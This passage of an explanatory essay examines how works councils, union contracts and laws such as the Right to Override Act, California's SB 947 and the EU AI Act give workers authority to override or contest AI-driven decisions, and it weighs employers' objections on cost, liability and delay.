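However, a veto over monitoring mostly protects workers when software makes decisions about them. It does not directly settle whether a nurse must follow an alert about when to treat a patient. It can still help nurses indirectly, because software that records who overrode which alert can also be used to monitor them. A council could refuse to accept the records until the hospital agreed to terms about the alerts. For example, the terms might let nurses depart from an alert without permission and require the hospital to reopen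 negotiations before making any alert compulsory. The second term would also guard against the gradual loss of authority that Arthur Sidney calls authority drift.

A works council can use its rights well only if it understands the technology. INCODING, a research project, studied an industrial company and a delivery service in Germany that used software to organise work, and found that neither works council was able to analyse and shape the technology. At the delivery service, the council claimed that managers were informally using the data to discipline workers, which management denied. German law partly addresses this lack of expertise. According to the law firm Freshfields, the works constitution act treats an outside expert as necessary for the council in certain cases involving AI. In those cases, the council does not have to argue that it needs one.

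Employers can sometimes avoid having a works council. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes rulings by three regional labour courts, in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg. Employees in such cases got their shifts and assignments from an app and had no human managers on site. The courts held that employees can elect a works council at a site only if it has established human management, and that instructions from an app or an AI do not count. Appeals were pending when the firm wrote. If the rulings stand, a company that replaces local managers with software may also take away workers' main way to object to that software.

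An employer can also escape an agreement by moving the work elsewhere. Doellgast and co-authors compared negotiations over AI in several countries and found that the negotiations worked better where employers could not easily escape the result, for instance by outsourcing. A call centre's agreement on monitoring gives workers little protection if the company can send the calls to a subcontractor without one. Doellgast draws a similar conclusion from call centres in Germany and Norway, where worker representatives protected staff privacy. In an interview with Greco (2023), she calls legal rights "crucial" and adds that countries can secure them in different ways.

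### Does it help to involve workers?

Heise's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports encouraging results from a Weizenbaum Institute study of 440 companies in Germany with more than 50 employees. In over 230 of them, researchers interviewed both management and the chair of the works council. Management had actively involved the council from the start in about 53% of cases, and in those cases there were significantly fewer complaints that AI had made work more intense.

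The difference might not be due to the council. Companies that involve it early may treat their staff better in other ways, or may introduce milder systems that nobody has reason to object to. Less intense work also doesn't mean that workers have more authority. Employee representatives in the survey feared that workers were gradually losing scope for action, while managers were more optimistic. The Oxford Internet Institute, in *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, describes workers' influence over how firms use AI as "largely unstudied". One study, *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026), compares how works councils in three German technology companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools. All three had the same national law behind them, so any difference in their influence must have other causes.

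The OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a more direct test, a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The workers used a simulated algorithmic management system that could run in different ways, with different effects on the firm's productivity and the workers' job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how the system should operate and agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

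The result depends partly on that judgement, and people who have just negotiated a compromise may think too well of it. A simulation also cannot show how a design would work over a year on a factory floor. Still, managers would be expected to notice if a design threatened productivity, and workers if it made their jobs worse, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either side's opinion alone. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries.

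*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) states the finding more strongly, as consultation having preserved productivity gains while improving job quality, but omits whose assessment this was. The experiment's results may also apply less to other countries than they seem to. The firms were in Germany, where a works council can block a monitoring system it objects to, so managers had good reason to take workers' suggestions seriously. Consultation might achieve much less where employers are free to ignore those suggestions.

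Aloisi and De Stefano doubt that consultation is enough. They argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence, so collective bargaining should cover both its introduction and its design. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, also considers existing protections for workers inadequate. Its *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) discusses a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and describes the spread of tools that monitor and evaluate workers as alarming.

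### What a union contract can reserve

Where there is no works council, a union can try to write decision rights into a contract. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) points to Hollywood's writers and actors, who, without waiting for Congress to act on generative AI, used strikes and bargaining to win rules on how studios could use scripts, voices and likenesses.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement let a screenwriter use AI software if the studio consented, but barred the studio from requiring her to use it. This protects writers more than a right to reject the software's suggestions would, because a writer who must first read an AI's draft of a scene may find it hard to imagine the scene any other way.

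A nurses' union could bargain for something similar, but a right to refuse the tool altogether suits nurses less well than writers. A writer who works without AI may take longer or write a duller script, while a nurse who ignores sepsis alerts may miss a dying patient. A better clause for nurses would require the hospital to show them the alerts and let them decide how to respond.

A union contract protects workers' decision rights better than a company policy does because the employer cannot change it alone before it expires. When it expires, the union has to win those rights again, perhaps by accepting lower pay. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, so the rest depend on their employers or on the law.

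### Laws for workers who make decisions

Laws on AI at work mostly protect people who are subject to software's decisions, and very few protect workers who use software to make decisions. The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, is the most ambitious attempt to protect these workers, but it is not yet law. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate committee responsible for health and labour. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

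The bill covers employers of health professionals that use AI to support clinical decisions, and it defines such AI broadly enough to include simple alarms based on clinical guidelines. Employers would have to let professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when the professionals judge an override appropriate for the patient. Employers could not dismiss, discipline or demote them for overriding an output, or give them a worse schedule or a bad performance review for it.

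Under these rules, Melissa Beebe could probably have rejected the sepsis alert without first finding a physician. But the right applies only within a professional's scope of practice, which is what their licence allows them to do. A hospital could argue that starting or withholding the sepsis protocol is a doctor's decision, and the two sides would again disagree about who had formal authority.

The bill would also require an employer's policy to restrict override data, the records of who followed the AI and who did not. The policy would have to forbid sharing such data about an identifiable person, except to inform a patient about their care or in legal proceedings such as malpractice cases. This limit is useful, but the hospital could still collect the data, and managers might claim that reading the log is not "sharing" it. A nurse with a bad review would then have to rely on the separate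 ban on retaliation, and the dispute would be about whether her overrides were the real reason for the review.

Each employer would also need an AI committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, including members of any union that represents the staff. It would meet at least every three months to review the employer's policies and suggest improvements. The committee's role would be only consultative, because the employer would have to review its suggestions but could reject them all.

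The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* would enforce its ban on retaliation more strongly than the right to override itself. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation. A nurse punished for an override could also sue, ask the court to reinstate her while the case continued, and receive between $5,000 and $20,000 in statutory damages for each violation. But if a hospital never adopted an override policy, she could only complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, which might not act.

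Real authority requires knowledge, an independent view, time and freedom. The bill would greatly increase nurses' freedom and would add somewhat to their knowledge by requiring employers to train staff in the AI's limitations and possible biases. It would not reduce the number of patients per nurse, so a nurse with the right to override an alert might still have only two minutes to examine the patient, which is too little time to judge whether she should.

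A House bill from July 2026 relies much more on a physician's sign-off. It concerns Medicare Advantage, private health insurance that the US government pays for, mostly for older people. Insurers often require approval before treatment, and some use AI to help decide. According to the Office of Congressman Herb Conaway's *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (2026), a qualified physician would have to review and approve every AI-assisted refusal. The physician would also have to attest that they had exercised independent medical judgement and that AI had not generated or dictated the refusal.

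A physician could sign the attestation sincerely and still have followed the AI, as many analysts in the Anthropic trial did. The bill's audits may be more useful. They would let federal officials inspect an insurer's algorithms, employee practices and overturn rates, meaning how often its refusals are reversed on appeal. If an insurer's physicians signed 400 refusals a day and patients won most of their appeals, auditors would have good reason to doubt that anyone had exercised judgement.

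This bill's main purpose is to protect patients. Conaway's announcement describes no protection for a physician who refuses to sign, so an insurer might replace her with one who will sign.

The European Union's AI Act takes a third approach by placing duties on companies. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the systems' output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply to many high-risk uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as managing employees.

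The word "authority" in Article 26 is promising, but the employer chooses who has it. A hospital could name one senior doctor as overseer and still require every nurse to get permission before overriding an alert. As Freshfields notes, the Act does not affect employers' duties under EU or national law to inform or consult workers, so a German works council keeps its existing powers.

Outside health care, workers who make decisions with AI have less legal protection. Neither American bill would help a loan officer whose decisions must match a credit model's output. In Europe, her protection would depend on whether her bank had chosen her to oversee the model.

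### Laws for workers about whom software decides

California has gone further for workers who face discipline or dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output in the decision.

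On paper, the reviewer can reject a decision and the employer has to accept her rejection. The law is weaker on approvals, because it lets her corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. Suppose a hospital's software flags a nurse as slow because of long gaps between the tasks she records. A reviewer could open the same records, confirm the gaps, and approve a warning without learning that the nurse had spent the time calming a confused patient who kept trying to get out of bed. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", which would have meant asking the nurse or her colleagues.

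The bill lost other protections as it moved through the legislature, as its successive versions show (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). Amendments removed a provision letting workers sue for damages, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Workers can now request only a description of their last 12 months of data, not a copy. The text also changed from "worker" to "employee" and dropped decisions to deactivate someone's account, which probably leaves out many people who find work through apps.

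The fine is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $180, so an employer that cared only about money would skip it unless the chance of being fined was above 36% ($180 / $500). Prosecutors can also ask courts for further remedies, including punitive damages, and few employers want a public case about dismissing people by algorithm. But an employee who could sue would have a much stronger reason to pursue a violation than an official with thousands of other complaints.

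One provision should help in such cases by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that a system played a part in disciplining an employee. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Otherwise, employees would have to prove what happened inside software they had never seen.

Protection under European data-protection law also depends on how large a part the software played in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where exceptions allow such decisions, people can often demand human intervention and contest the result. An employer might try to escape the rule by having someone approve every decision without looking. The researcher Ben Wagner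 calls this quasi-automation and, according to SmarterArticles, warned in 2019 that rules written for purely automated decisions do not apply to it. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it.

Data protection also does not cover many workplace problems. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

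The EU's Platform Work Directive covers more of these problems, but only for digital platform workers, such as delivery riders. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and on that day the Commission was still urging them to adopt the rules fully. A right to contest gives a rider more than the notice a Californian employee receives, but how much more will depend on each country's courts and on whether reviewers can reverse a decision in practice.

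Ordinary workplaces increasingly use the same kind of software. In an October 2026 survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. The Commission plans to extend protection to conventional employment with its Quality Jobs Act, due on 15 December 2026. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would stop algorithms from dismissing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that drafts would also make member states responsible for keeping algorithmic management proportionate, in consultation with unions and employers. The text could still change before the Commission adopts it, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to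 agree.

A union's right to request a review could solve a problem that individual rights do not. A nurse with a bad rota cannot tell whether the software made a mistake with hers or gives everyone bad rotas, and she may be afraid to ask. Her union can compare 200 rotas and request a review without naming her.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it | Real authority or a signature? |
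|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (US bill) | Health professionals who decide with AI | A regulator; the worker too, if punished | Real authority, if she also has the time to judge |
| Medicare Advantage bill (US) | Mainly patients | Federal auditors | A signature, unless audits test it |
| AI Act (EU) | People affected by high-risk AI | National authorities | Real authority only for those the employer chooses |
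| SB 947 (California) | Employees facing discipline or dismissal | State officials and prosecutors | A binding "no", but an easy "yes" |
| Data-protection law (EU) | Anyone facing a fully automated decision | Regulators and the person affected | A person to appeal to |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Platform workers | Depends on national law | A review, as strong as each country makes it |

### Employers' objections

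Employers complain most often about cost. According to SmarterArticles, Newsom vetoed a predecessor of SB 947 in October 2025 because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, has likewise objected to rules that make firms meet a long list of requirements for every tool. A company may run dozens of programs that score or rank something, and explaining each one to every employee would take a lot of work and probably inform very few.

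Legislators responded to the veto by narrowing the law. SB 947 excludes tools such as spam filters and calculators, and it requires notice only after an employer has relied primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone. *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, attributes the removal of advance notice to the veto. The narrower law is cheaper to comply with, but employees now learn about a system only after it has harmed them, too late to influence its design. Employers could give early notice more cheaply by informing a works council or union once about each system instead of writing to every employee.

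The objection about liability is more serious, because a hospital that has to let nurses override an accurate alert may have to pay compensation when a nurse is wrong. The Right to Override Act protects any override that the nurse judged appropriate at the time, no matter how much better the AI is at that kind of decision. This conflicts with the view that an AI should make the decision when that would save many more patients.

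The bill protects a nurse's decision to override the AI, but a hospital could still discipline a nurse who dismissed an alert without going to see the patient, because the reason would be the failure to examine him. The hospital could also review the AI's results and use them to persuade its staff. But if nurses examined every patient carefully and still did much worse than the AI, the bill would give the hospital no way to change who decides. Legislators could add one. For example, if a hospital showed an independent body, with staff representatives present, that the AI did clearly better on the hospital's own patients, it could ask for an exemption for that one decision. The exemption would expire after two years unless the hospital showed the same again.

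Employers also worry that negotiations take too long. If a sepsis alert would save two lives a month, delaying it for a three-month negotiation could lead to six deaths. Leading AI models also change several times a year, so an agreement about one may be out of date before anyone signs it. According to Heise, Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute accepts that consulting a works council can slow a rollout but considers the time worthwhile because it helps people accept the system. That is a reasonable argument for office software, but it doesn't justify holding back an alert that could save lives during the delay.

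Negotiators can avoid much of the delay. The CHRO Association advises employers to write agreements about categories of AI use instead of named products, so that the terms survive when the software changes. Workers should want this too, because an employer could escape an agreement about one product by buying another. In an urgent case, a hospital could switch the alerts on at once as optional advice and negotiate afterwards about anything stronger. Patients would get most of the benefit immediately, and nurses would keep the authority to decide until they or an arbitrator agreed to a change.
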